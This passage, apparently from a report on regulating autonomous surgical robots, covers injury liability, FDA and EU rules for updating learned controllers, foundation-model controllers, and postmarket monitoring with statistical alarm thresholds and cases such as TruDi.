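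Whether people say they would accept a robot is a weak guide to whether they will consent to one. In a test where the Aletta robot scanned for veins but never inserted a needle, 86% of 78 outpatients said they would accept a robotic blood draw. After a real robotic draw, 18% of patients surveyed said they would prefer a person next time. Both figures concern blood draws, which have far less serious consequences than placing a clip beside the main bile duct.

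### Who answers for harm

The law is clearer about each party's duties during a study than about who is liable if a patient is injured. In the United States, the investigator must protect the participants and control the use of the device, while the company must choose qualified surgeons and monitor the study. After an injury, the surgeon may face a claim for negligence and the company may face one for a defective product. The hospital may also face a claim. *Next‐Generation Surgery* describes liability for accidents with autonomous surgical robots as unresolved.

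US consent forms cannot ask participants to waive their legal rights or release anyone from liability for negligence. The forms must explain whether compensation or treatment is available after an injury, but US device rules do not require the company to pay compensation, so an injured patient may have to sue for it. EU law, by contrast, requires the company to arrange cover for injuries before the study begins.

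Investigators will often be able to tell from the logs who made a mistake. Suppose the robot wrongly clips the main bile duct. If the surgeon marked the wrong tube without the software's help and the robot went there, the surgeon made the first error. If the software had already highlighted the wrong tube, the company shares responsibility for the surgeon's choice. If the robot drifted after a correct approval, the fault lies mainly with the controller or the safety layer. The protocol should name someone independent of the company to preserve the recordings, because the company would otherwise control the best evidence against itself.

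A company can fairly hold the supervising surgeon responsible for a robot's error only if the surgeon had enough information and time to prevent it. If the company's own tests show that surgeons overlook some wrong placements, it cannot reasonably blame the surgeon for overlooking one in the study. The company should agree in writing to pay for the first patients' treatment and compensation if they are injured, without requiring proof of fault. These patients accept a risk mainly for the benefit of others, and they should not have to prove what a neural network did.

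## Updating the controller after authorisation

If the clip-placing robot reaches the market, the company will soon want to change it. Every operation produces recordings, a few of which show mistakes, and retraining on these recordings may improve the controller. The company then has to find out whether it can release the new version without further approval from the regulator.

### Why regulators prefer frozen models

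As long as a model is frozen, its test results apply to the version in use. After an injury, investigators can also load the same parameters and replay the same images. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that AI devices on the market were "locked", meaning their algorithms could not change in use.

A frozen controller repeats its mistakes until the company releases a new version. Suppose 200 robots each perform 250 operations a year, and the controller reaches for the wrong duct in 0.2% of them, or 100 a year. The company finds the cause and retrains the network, but the change needs a new 510(k). The clearance that added ScoPilot, the camera-following software, to Moon Surgical's Maestro took 220 days, according to Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA records. In that time, the old controller would reach for the wrong duct about 60 more times, and surgeons would stop most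 of these errors but not necessarily all.

Releasing an update quickly is also risky, because retraining can make the controller worse at tasks it used to do well. To address this, the FDA reviews the planned changes, and how they will be tested, before the company makes them.

### The three parts of a US change plan

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) is a set of future changes that the FDA authorises together with the device. The agency authorised the first ones as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). In December 2022, Congress added them to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act as section 515C, under which a company needs no new 510(k) or PMA supplement for a change that follows its authorised plan. The FDA also accepts plans in De Novo requests and expects to write special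 controls for them.

The current guidance for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which replaced a version from December 2024. Both ask for the same three parts:

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change, how often the company expects to make it, and whether software or people will carry it out. It also states whether every robot gets the same change or each hospital gets its own.
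2. The modification protocol explains how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it. It sets the acceptance criteria in advance. If a new version fails them and the company cannot trace the failure to something outside the plan, it may not release that version.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together, including their effects on the hardware.

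FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan contain a limited number of specific changes that the company can verify and validate. Every change must stay within the device's intended use, and generally within its indications too. The clip-placing company could therefore include retraining on more planned operations, but probably not adding acutely inflamed patients if the indications exclude them.

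Small departures from the plan can also require a new submission. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a company follows its plan for retraining software that recommends ventilator settings, but needs a new submission because it has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. Releasing a significant change outside the plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", which are legal grounds for seizing it. Changing the plan usually requires another submission.

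RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* reports on a research letter covering 2023 to 2025, which found that most makers of AI devices did not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) and called this a "missed opportunity". The FDA record of the da Vinci SP surgical robot's clearance in December 2025 shows no authorised PCCP.

### What the FDA authorised for ScoPilot

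ScoPilot's plan came with a 510(k) that Moon Surgical submitted on 31 March 2025 and the FDA (2025) cleared 88 days later. The public summary lists two changes:

- Moon Surgical may retrain the model on new data so that it detects the instrument types already covered more accurately, and recognises more brands of them.
- It may add cautery hooks, which cut tissue with electric current, as another type of instrument to recognise.

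For both, the company has to repeat the tests it used for the instrument types already cleared, with equivalent performance measures. The original tests used videos kept separate from the training data, including videos of brands that were not in that data. They measured average precision, which reflects how many detections are correct, and average recall, which reflects how many instruments the model finds. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to meet the company's specification, but the summary does not give the figure. A Moon Surgical employee installs each new version, and users receive a release note and a new manual.

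The plan lets the company retrain the part of the software that recognises instruments. It does not let the company give the robot a new task or loosen the limits on its speed and torque. It covers only new versions that differ in the two listed ways, although the company's description sounds broader. Moon Surgical (2025) announced a plan "to evolve" ScoPilot, and Medical Device Developments wrote that the plan lets the company develop, test and deploy new versions efficiently.

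The same clearance let Maestro send only event logs and telemetry over Wi-Fi and 5G, so the company has to get the video it needs for retraining another way.

### A plan for a stitching controller

A harder case is a learned controller that joins two ends of intestine, the operation that STAR performed on pigs. Suppose the FDA has authorised a frozen version that stitches while the surgeon approves each site. The company's plan might allow retraining on more recordings, to place stitches more accurately in thin bowel, and support for new cameras that meet a stated resolution, frame rate and delay. New organs, higher pulling forces and any change to the runtime safety layer would need a new submission.

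The protocol would require training recordings from at least ten hospitals and test recordings from three others. The company would then have the new version make five joins in bowel from each of 60 slaughtered pigs. These numbers are illustrative.

| Measure | Acceptance limit |
|---|---|
| Stitch that catches the opposite wall and so narrows or closes the bowel | None in 300 joins |
| Spacing between stitches | Within 0.5 mm of the plan for at least 95% of stitches, at the lower confidence limit |
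| Pressure at which the join leaks | At least 90% of the average for the original version and for the latest one |
| Pulling force on the tissue | Never above 1.5 newtons |
| Blocked or frozen camera image | A safe stop in all 299 independent trials |

The third row names two versions because the FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the previous version, since small losses can add up. If the company compared only with the previous version and allowed each update's leak pressure to fall to 90% of that version's, five updates could each pass while leak pressure fell to 59% of the original.

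The rollback condition guards against problems that the tests miss. The FDA asks companies whether they will have criteria for returning devices to an earlier version. Here, the new controller would go first to five hospitals for 100 operations. The company would restore the old version after a single stitch through the opposite wall, or if surgeons took over in ten or more of the 100 operations. The usual takeover rate is 5%. If the new version were no worse than the old one, the takeover rule would trigger by chance about 3% of the time. It would trigger 55% of the time if the new version doubled the takeover rate, and 94% of the time if it tripled the rate.

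Rollback also has to be possible. A hospital that has bought one of the new cameras cannot return to a controller that does not support it, so its surgeons would have to stitch by hand.

The FDA might well refuse this plan, even though it accepted ScoPilot's, and the strongest reason is the evidence each update would need. Moon Surgical can test a new detector on recorded video in which a person has marked the correct answer in every frame. The stitching controller changes the tissue with each movement, so its manufacturer has to test it physically. If joins on the same animal are correlated at 0.2, 300 joins are equivalent to about 167 independent ones. Even if none of them had a stitch through the opposite wall, the true rate of this error could be as high as 1.8% of joins. Showing a rate below 0.5% would take one join on each of 598 pigs, for every release.

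Removed bowel also does not heal, so the five tests would miss a controller that pulls the thread slightly tighter than before and cuts off the blood supply. The company could add a survival study in animals to the protocol, but would then save little time over a new submission.

The consequences of a failure also differ. Unlike a badly aimed camera, a stitch through the opposite wall of the bowel may go unnoticed until the bowel is blocked. The FDA considers the benefits and risks of each device, and the 2024 guidance states that a change suitable for one device's plan may not suit another's.

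If the FDA refuses the plan, it may still authorise the robot once the company withdraws the plan. A smaller plan would also have a better chance. The company could limit the plan to the new cameras, or build the controller so that one network finds the edges of the bowel and fixed rules compute the needle's path. Retraining only that network would resemble what the FDA allowed for ScoPilot, though the network's errors would still affect where the robot stitches.

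### Changes under EU law

The MDR has no equivalent of section 515C. For a Class III device, the company needs its notified body's approval before any change that could affect safety, performance or the conditions of use. The notified body then decides whether to supplement the certificate or begin a new assessment. For most Class IIb devices, the MDR expressly requires notice only of substantial changes to the quality system or to the range of devices that system covers. The company's contract with its notified body usually also requires it to report significant design changes.

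The MDR uses the phrase "significant change" for devices still on sale under certificates from the older directives. They can no longer be sold on that basis if their design or purpose changes significantly. The coordination group's guidance on these devices counts a changed algorithm as significant, along with software that replaces a user's input with a closed loop. Bug fixes and security patches normally do not count. The clip-placing robot would be too new for these rules, but they suggest how a notified body would assess a retrained network.

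Under the AI Act, a high-risk system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which the Act defines as a change that the provider did not plan in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn after sale, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider fixed in advance at that assessment and described in the technical documentation. Planned retraining of a frozen model also seems to be exempt, because the definition covers only unplanned changes.

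This removes only the AI Act's requirement for a new assessment, although it resembles a European PCCP. The MDR's rules on changes still apply, so a notified body may have to approve a retrained controller even if the AI Act requires no new assessment. The company can ask the notified body to review the plan at certification to speed up later approvals, but the MDR gives the company no right to skip them.

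A robot already on sale when the AI Act's duties begin in August 2028 will not have had an AI Act assessment, so the company will have had no chance to specify planned changes in advance under the Act. The robot's first major retraining after that date could therefore make the whole Act apply to it.

### Models that adapt in use

"Adaptive" can describe a device that adjusts itself to the current patient within limits the company has tested, or one that learns from all its patients and changes its behaviour for the next.

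People with type 1 diabetes already use the first kind. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the pump. The FDA approved the first such system in 2016 and has regulated the controllers as Class II devices since 2019. The iLet, which it cleared in 2023, starts from the user's body weight alone, then calculates doses from the glucose readings. In a 13-week randomised trial of 326 people, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2022, HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, fell from 7.9% to 7.3% with the iLet and stayed at 7.7% with usual care. Severe low blood sugar was somewhat more frequent with the device, but the difference could have been due to chance.

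The FDA could authorise an insulin pump that adapts to its user because the rule for adapting is fixed. Every pump runs the same code, and only the doses differ between users. A company can test the rule on thousands of simulated patients, and in 2008 the FDA accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests.

A stitching robot could adapt in the same way. It might pull gently on the bowel before the first stitch, estimate the tissue's stiffness k, and set the thread tension T to

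T = min(T_max, max(T_min, a·k))

where a is a constant that the company fixed in advance. Whatever the estimate, the tension stays between T_min and T_max, and the robot discards the estimate after the operation. The company can test both extremes and several values between them. With three such settings there are eight combinations of extremes, which is still practical. A network with millions of adjustable parameters has no such short list, so limits on each parameter would not tell the company what the robot can do.

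The comparison with insulin has limits. The glucose sensor takes 288 readings a day of the glucose level the controller is trying to control, so a wrong dose shows up and the user can often correct it by eating sugar. A surgical robot has one attempt at the join and gets no reading of whether it will heal.

Fleet-wide learning is riskier, because an error in one update reaches every hospital. If each update had a 2% chance of containing a dangerous fault that testing misses, the chance of at least one such fault in a year would be about 8% with four updates and 65% with weekly updates. If each hospital's robots learned only from local operations, a fault would stay local, but 200 hospitals would soon have 200 different controllers, each with hardly any evidence to support it.

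The FDA will consider plans that include automatic updates, and suggests that companies limit how much an update may change. For a controller that handles tissue, collecting data from the whole fleet and releasing a tested, frozen version once or twice a year would keep most of the benefit of learning from every hospital, though improvements would arrive later.

### Controllers built on another company's model

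A company may have developed its controller from a foundation model, a general-purpose network pre-trained by others, such as π0 or Gr00t-H. Many of these models, including π0, generate movements with methods related to those used to generate images, so they arguably count as generative AI.

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices and accepted comments until 19 October. *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the page that introduces the paper, states that the paper is not guidance and proposes no change of policy. According to Covington, formal policy could be months or years away, since the agency's 2019 paper on AI devices took years to become guidance.

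The paper rates the risk of a software function by how independently the function acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) gives the four levels of independence, which would apply to the gallbladder operation roughly as follows.

| Activity | Possible function in gallbladder surgery |
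|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | Outlines the ducts on the screen |
| Informational, action-directing | Tells the surgeon where to put the clip |
| Action-taking, supervised by a clinician | Places the clip while the surgeon watches |
| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Places the clip without supervision |

The severity of the consequences can matter more than how independently the software acts. In the paper's example, software that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection poses less risk than software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision. The clip-placing robot would be near the severe end. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports rating risk by both consequences and independence but recommends refining the scheme. Covington points out that the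 paper does not connect the grid to Classes I, II and III, so the company could not use it to determine whether it needs a De Novo request or a PMA.

Changes to the outside model are a separate problem. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognises that a device may change because its manufacturer retrains it, because the model keeps evolving, or because the model's developer issues an update. The agency is considering responses ranging from a note in the manufacturer's quality records to advance authorisation, with PCCPs as one option. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) advises companies to negotiate a fixed model version and notice of changes, and to rerun a standard test every night to catch unannounced changes, though Innolitics sells regulatory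 services to such companies.

Unannounced changes matter most for software that queries a model on someone else's servers. A surgical robot can and should store its own copy of the network, because it cannot wait for an internet connection while its jaws are around a duct. The network's developer then cannot change the robot's behaviour without the robot manufacturer's help.

Also, the company may not hear about a flaw the developer has found, and the developer may stop supporting the old version. Moving to a new version means adapting and testing the controller again from the beginning, and a newer version is not always better, as a later π0's failure in the bowel-grasping experiments showed. A PCCP that allowed "updates to the underlying model" would therefore be too vague, and the FDA would probably treat the replacement as a new controller.

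The company may also know little about how the developer trained the model. To address this, the paper suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File". The developer would send confidential information directly to the FDA, and device companies could refer to it with the developer's permission but without seeing it. Innolitics lists the contents the FDA is considering, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in health care, and commitments to give notice of updates.

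For the clip-placing robot, the origin of the data may be the most useful item. If the model learned from public surgical videos and the company tests the controller on some of the same videos, the results will look too good, and only the model's developer can discover that overlap. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a master file would not authorise the model for any use. The device company would still have to prove that its own product is safe and effective. Developers also have little reason to take part, because medical robots are a small market. In its question on the subject, the FDA acknowledges a "limited incentive to disclose".

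The paper's boldest idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before authorisation in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics argues strongly for this, saying that a study before launch covers one version and one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could have predicted. The argument is good for software whose mistakes a clinician can correct before anyone acts on them, but much weaker for a robot that closes clips or stitches bowel, because monitoring finds the fault only after a patient has been exposed to it. The exchange would make more sense for a controller that still needs the surgeon to approve every clip, because a wrong choice would then leave a record and usually do no harm.

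## Monitoring the device in everyday use

Accepting more uncertainty before authorisation in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards makes sense only if the monitoring works. Once the clip-placing robot is on sale, its manufacturer must report injuries and dangerous malfunctions. These reporting duties suit devices that fail because a part breaks, but a learned controller can also fail when nothing is broken.

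### Reporting duties in the United States

A manufacturer has 30 calendar days to tell the FDA that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, according to the eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again. The manufacturer must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause.

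According to FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, hospitals have ten working days to report a suspected device-related death to both the agency and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer alone. They do not have to report malfunctions.

The FDA can also order a study of a device already on sale. Section 522 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers Class II and III devices whose failure would be reasonably likely to have serious health consequences, and the clip-placing robot is such a device. After the order, the manufacturer has 30 days to submit a plan and 15 months to start the study. For a PMA device, the agency can also require a study as a condition of approval. A study could measure how often patients suffer bile duct injuries with the robot, a rate that can't be calculated from individual reports.

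RAPS's *Postmarket Requirements for Medical Devices* lists separate US rules for voluntary recalls, FDA notification and recalls that the FDA orders. A manufacturer that corrects or removes devices to reduce a risk to health has ten working days to notify the FDA. Hospitals do not always have to return a recalled device or stop using it. If a company retrains a controller because it confuses two ducts, installing the new version would normally count as a recall, even though the robots stay in the hospitals. With an authorised change plan, the company does not need to make a new submission, but it must still notify the FDA of the recall.

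### Duties in the European Union

The European Union's MDR requires manufacturers to look for problems as well as report them. They need a surveillance plan and a system that actively collects data throughout the device's life, and they must use the results to update the risk analysis, the instructions and the clinical evaluation. The plan must include clinical follow-up of patients or justify leaving it out. For the clip-placing robot, the company might follow 1,000 consecutive patients for a year, the same period as in the first study.

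The Medical Device Coordination Group published guidance on postmarket surveillance systems on 19 December 2025 (Al-Faruque, *MDCG outlines postmarket surveillance expectations under MDR/IVDR*, 2026). OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-10* (2026) calls it the group's first dedicated guidance on the subject.

For a Class IIb or III device, the manufacturer also updates a periodic safety report at least once a year. It contains the findings of the clinical follow-up, the current balance of benefits and risks, the number of devices sold and, where practicable, how often hospitals use them. The usage figures let a reader turn a count of injuries into a rate. The notified body reviews each report for a Class III device.

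The EU reporting deadlines are shorter than the American ones. The deadlines in the table run from the day the manufacturer learns of the event.

| Event | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 days | 10 days |
| Serious injury | 30 days | 15 days, or 10 if unanticipated |
| Malfunction that could cause serious harm | 30 days | 15 days |
| Serious threat to public health | 5 working days | 2 days |

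After a serious incident, the manufacturer must tell the authorities before altering the device in a way that could affect the investigation. For a learned controller, this means keeping a copy of the exact parameters and settings, because an update that overwrote them could destroy the best evidence.

The MDR also requires a report when minor incidents or expected side effects become significantly more frequent or severe and may upset the balance of benefits and risks. The European Commission's draft *Questions and Answers on Trend reporting* (2024) explains that the company sets the thresholds, statistical method and observation period, and counts events worldwide. A company could use this rule to monitor takeovers, but it would first have to classify them as incidents.

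The proposed reform of the MDR would extend the deadline for reporting serious incidents from 15 to 30 days and make periodic safety reports less frequent, according to Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation*. The trade association MedTech Europe (2026) argues that much of the current reporting is redundant, because reports of serious incidents rose by over 20% while corrective actions rose by only 1%. The figures fit that explanation, but they could also mean that manufacturers were slow to act. The fleet of 200 robots in the earlier example performs about 2,000 operations in 15 days and 4,100 in 30, so the longer deadline could double the number of patients exposed before the authority learns of a fault.

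From August 2028, the AI Act will also require a monitoring system for high-risk AI. The Act adds little to incident reporting, because for medical devices its incident reports cover only infringements of fundamental rights (SpringLex, 2024). Hospitals must report serious incidents to the provider "immediately", which means within 24 hours under draft Commission guidance, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The Act's requirement for automatic event logs is more useful, since without a log a manufacturer has little to monitor.

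### Failures that nobody reports

Suppose the controller moves the jaws towards the main bile duct, and the surgeon stops it and places the clip by hand. No part has broken and nobody is hurt. An American hospital has no duty to report the event, and the surgeon may regard it as ordinary supervision.

The manufacturer might have a duty to report, but only if it learns what happened. It could then argue that the robot had not malfunctioned, since the instructions disclose that the controller approaches the wrong duct in up to 0.2% of attempts. That argument would be weak, because a controller that reaches for the wrong duct is not performing as intended. The MDR is clearer, as its definition of a serious incident includes events that might have led to serious harm, and a manufacturer that is unsure whether an event qualifies must report it anyway.

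Other failures produce no event that anyone could report. A clip may close too near the junction, so that the duct narrows months later and a different hospital treats the patient. After a hospital buys a new camera, the takeover rate may rise gradually from 4% to 6%, while every takeover looks routine. Guzman and colleagues call this kind of decline performance drift and argue that the current rules give too little direction on detecting it. The British regulator, the MHRA, has also warned that software incidents may not be obvious, according to Citeline's *MHRA Issues Guidance On Recognizing And Reporting Medtech Software Adverse Events*.

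### Better signals

The company can learn more from four signals that the robot or the hospital can record in every operation.

| Signal | What a change may mean | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeovers per procedure | The controller is making more errors | Time, phase and the surgeon's reason | The rate also falls when surgeons stop paying attention |
| Safety-layer interventions | The controller is commanding riskier movements | The original and the filtered command | The layer does nothing if the no-go zone surrounds the wrong duct |
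| Unusual inputs | The cameras, lighting or patients have changed | Images, or the network's internal description of them | Unfamiliar anatomy can look familiar |
| Outcomes by hospital and patient group | Patients are suffering harm that nobody noticed in the operating room | Complications, readmissions and later repairs | Results arrive late, and some patients go elsewhere |

The signals are more informative when read together. If surgeons take over less often while the safety layer intervenes as often as before, the surgeons may have become complacent. The company also needs to know how often surgeons chose not to start the controller, because the takeover rate will drop if they stop using it on difficult gallbladders.

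One way to detect unusual inputs is to measure how far each image lies from the training images. The network turns an image into a list of numbers z, and the software computes

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

where μ is the average of these lists over the training images and Σ describes how they vary. The company might set the limit so that 1% of ordinary images exceed it. If 6% exceed it at one hospital, someone should check the camera and the mix of patients there, even if no surgeon has complained.

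All four signals can miss an error that neither the surgeon nor the software detected and that has not yet harmed the patient. Surgeons who do not work for the company should therefore review a random sample of recordings from uneventful operations.

This monitoring needs video. An hour-long operation recorded at 10 megabits per second takes up 4.5 gigabytes, and the whole fleet would produce 225 terabytes a year. Keeping only the two minutes around clip placement would cut that to 7.5 terabytes, which is easy to store. Privacy is the harder problem, because a hospital has to link each recording to the patient's later outcome without giving the company the patient's name. The camera may also film staff when someone takes it out of the body.

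### How surprising are 30 takeovers?

Suppose surgeons normally take over in 4% of procedures. In 500 procedures, the company expects 20 takeovers. If procedures are independent, the standard deviation is

√(500 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 4.4

so 30 takeovers is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average. The exact binomial probability of 30 or more is 2.0%. For a single check, that is surprising enough to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the controller has changed.

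The alarm threshold depends on how many false alarms the company will accept and how small a change it wants to catch.

| Alarm at | False alarm, if the rate is still 4% | Chance of an alarm if the rate is 6% | Chance of an alarm if the rate is 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 takeovers | 2.0% | 53% | 96% |
| 32 takeovers | 0.7% | 38% | 92% |
| 35 takeovers | 0.1% | 20% | 82% |

A company that accepts a 1% false-alarm rate would set the threshold at 32. If it applied that threshold separately to 200 hospitals, it would still expect one or two false alarms for every 500 procedures per hospital. Raising the threshold to 35 would make any false alarm unlikely, but the company would then miss four out of five hospitals where the rate had risen to 6%. It is better to keep the lower threshold and treat an alarm as a reason to watch the recordings, which takes little work, rather than to withdraw the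 robot.

Waiting for 500 procedures is also slow, since a hospital that performs 250 a year would need two years. Statisticians who monitor surgeons' results use a cumulative sum chart, which tracks a score that changes after every operation. In a chart designed to detect a doubling of the takeover rate from 4% to 8%, the score rises by ln(0.08/0.04) = 0.69 after each takeover and falls by 0.043 after each operation without one, but never drops below zero. About 16 operations without a takeover cancel one takeover. At the 4% rate the score keeps returning to zero, and at 8% it climbs until it crosses a limit the company has chosen by simulation.

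### Harms that strike one patient in 2,000

Some harms are too rare for the first studies to reveal. By the 3/n rule used in the phantom trials, the company needs about 3 × 2,000 = 6,000 procedures for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one patient in 2,000. That would take one hospital 24 years but the fleet of 200 robots about six weeks, so the company needs to pool data across hospitals. The calculation assumes that someone recognises and records every case. If hospitals reported only one in ten, the company would need about 60,000 procedures, more than a year's work for the fleet.

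The company may also learn of a case without knowing whether the robot caused it. A clip dropped into the abdomen by the robot would be obvious, but surgeons already injure the main bile duct in about 0.3% of gallbladder removals. If the robot added one injury per 2,000 patients, the rate would rise from 0.30% to 0.35%. The company would need about 78,000 procedures to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, even if it knew the surgeons' rate exactly. Reviewing the log of each operation is a quicker way to look for the cause.

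### What reports and recalls have revealed

The largest body of evidence on surgical robots comes from the FDA's public database of device reports. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) analysed 10,624 reports from 2000 to 2013 and counted 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. The malfunctions included burnt or broken instrument pieces falling into patients, electrical arcing and instruments that moved unintentionally. From 2007 onward, reported injuries and deaths stayed at roughly 83 per 100,000 procedures.

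The rate of reported harm in the study is about 0.08% across all types of robotic surgery, well below the rate of bile duct injury in gallbladder removal alone. The reports mostly cover harm that someone connected to the robot, and that connection is easier to make when an instrument breaks than when the robot moves poorly. Surgeons controlled almost all the robots in the study, so it gives no failure rate for a learned controller.

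Reports on AI devices often lack the information an investigator would need. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports. They judged that AI might have contributed to the event in 108 of them and could not tell in 148. Lyell and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, examined 266 reports and traced most of the events to the data that went into the software. Errors in how people used the device were uncommon but about four times as likely to involve harm. These findings are a reason to record the clip-placing robot's camera image and the surgeon's actions as well as the controller's output.

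Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, February 2026). At least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. A report about an AI device need not involve its AI, so the others may concern parts such as a cable or a screen.

Researchers at Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale examined recalls of AI devices in an August 2025 letter in *JAMA Health Forum*. Reuters reported that they linked 60 devices to 182 recalls, and that 43% of those recalls came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for devices authorised under similar rules. The early recalls suggest that testing before release missed faults that appeared quickly in use, but they could also partly reflect manufacturers watching their new products closely. Recall counts also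 exclude faults that nobody found.

### The TruDi navigation system

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon picks.

In about three years before the change, the FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Afterwards it received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about where the instruments were. They included a leak of the fluid around the brain, a punctured skull base and two strokes after damage to a major artery.

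The two patients who had strokes are suing in Texas. One lawsuit claims that the product was arguably safer before it had AI, and another claims that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations in both cases and argues that it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong. It said there was "no credible evidence to show any causal connection" between the system, its AI and the alleged injuries.

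Integra is right that the reports cannot prove causation. They are unconfirmed, several may describe the same incident, and the FDA warns that they often lack detail. They also cannot show how often problems occur per operation. The number of reports per year rose roughly ninefold, from eight in three years to 100 in about four, but nobody has published how many operations used TruDi in each period. If use had also grown ninefold, the risk per operation might not have changed. Publicity and lawsuits can also prompt people to file reports.

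In September 2023 Acclarent recalled one version of TruDi because the screen showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) gives the cause as "Software Design Change" and lists 141 units. Acclarent told customers to stop using the affected curettes with the system until they had installed a new version. The record does not mention AI, and both lawsuits concern operations that open the sinuses with a balloon, so the recall does not settle either case. It does show that a change to navigation software can make a display wrong after release.

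Better records could answer many of the questions the reports leave open. If a navigation system stores its sensor readings, engineers can replay each operation through the software with and without the AI and compare the positions shown. The manufacturer must already investigate each event, so a lack of evidence is little reassurance unless the manufacturer has made this comparison and published the result.

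### Who should monitor

Manufacturers have the logs and engineers to investigate incidents, and a legal duty to do so, but they also have a reason to interpret ambiguous events in their own favour. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that its review found only one missed rhythm and no harm to patients, and attributed some of the incidents to problems with data display. The review may well be correct, but outsiders cannot check it because Medtronic declined to explain fully what had happened in each case.

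Guzman and colleagues point out that when one company makes the robot and another makes the software, current rules leave open which of them should monitor safety and report adverse events. They want automated reporting and predefined steps for when performance falls below a threshold, with surgeons' societies helping to choose clinically meaningful measures.

Hospitals see the patients, so they could be the first to detect a local problem, such as one caused by a new camera. But a hospital that does 250 procedures a year has too few cases to detect a rare harm, and few hospitals have staff who can analyse a controller's logs.

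An independent registry can pool outcomes from many hospitals and compare products. The MDR asks the Commission and member states to encourage registries. They have worked for implants. In 2010, figures from the registry for England and Wales showed that about one in eight patients needed another operation within five years of receiving DePuy's ASR metal hip, and the company recalled it worldwide. Repeat operations are easy to count, but a registry for learned controllers would also need the software version and the takeovers for each procedure, and manufacturers would have to supply them in a common format.

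Regulators can compel companies to act, but they depend on the data they receive and on having staff to analyse it. Reuters reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one FDA unit left during the staff cuts of early 2025. A spokesperson for the health department said the agency holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any other product and is still recruiting. The agency has not decided how to divide the work of monitoring. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency asks in its August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies should share this work, and suggests repeated benchmark tests and clinician reviews of sampled outputs.

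For a robot that clips or cuts, it is probably best for the manufacturer to collect the logs, hospitals to add the patient outcomes, and a registry that the manufacturer does not control to hold both. The manufacturer and the regulator would agree on alarm thresholds before launch, and the registry would notify the regulator automatically when a signal crossed one. The FDA could require this through the special controls for a De Novo device, and a notified body could make it a condition of the certificate.
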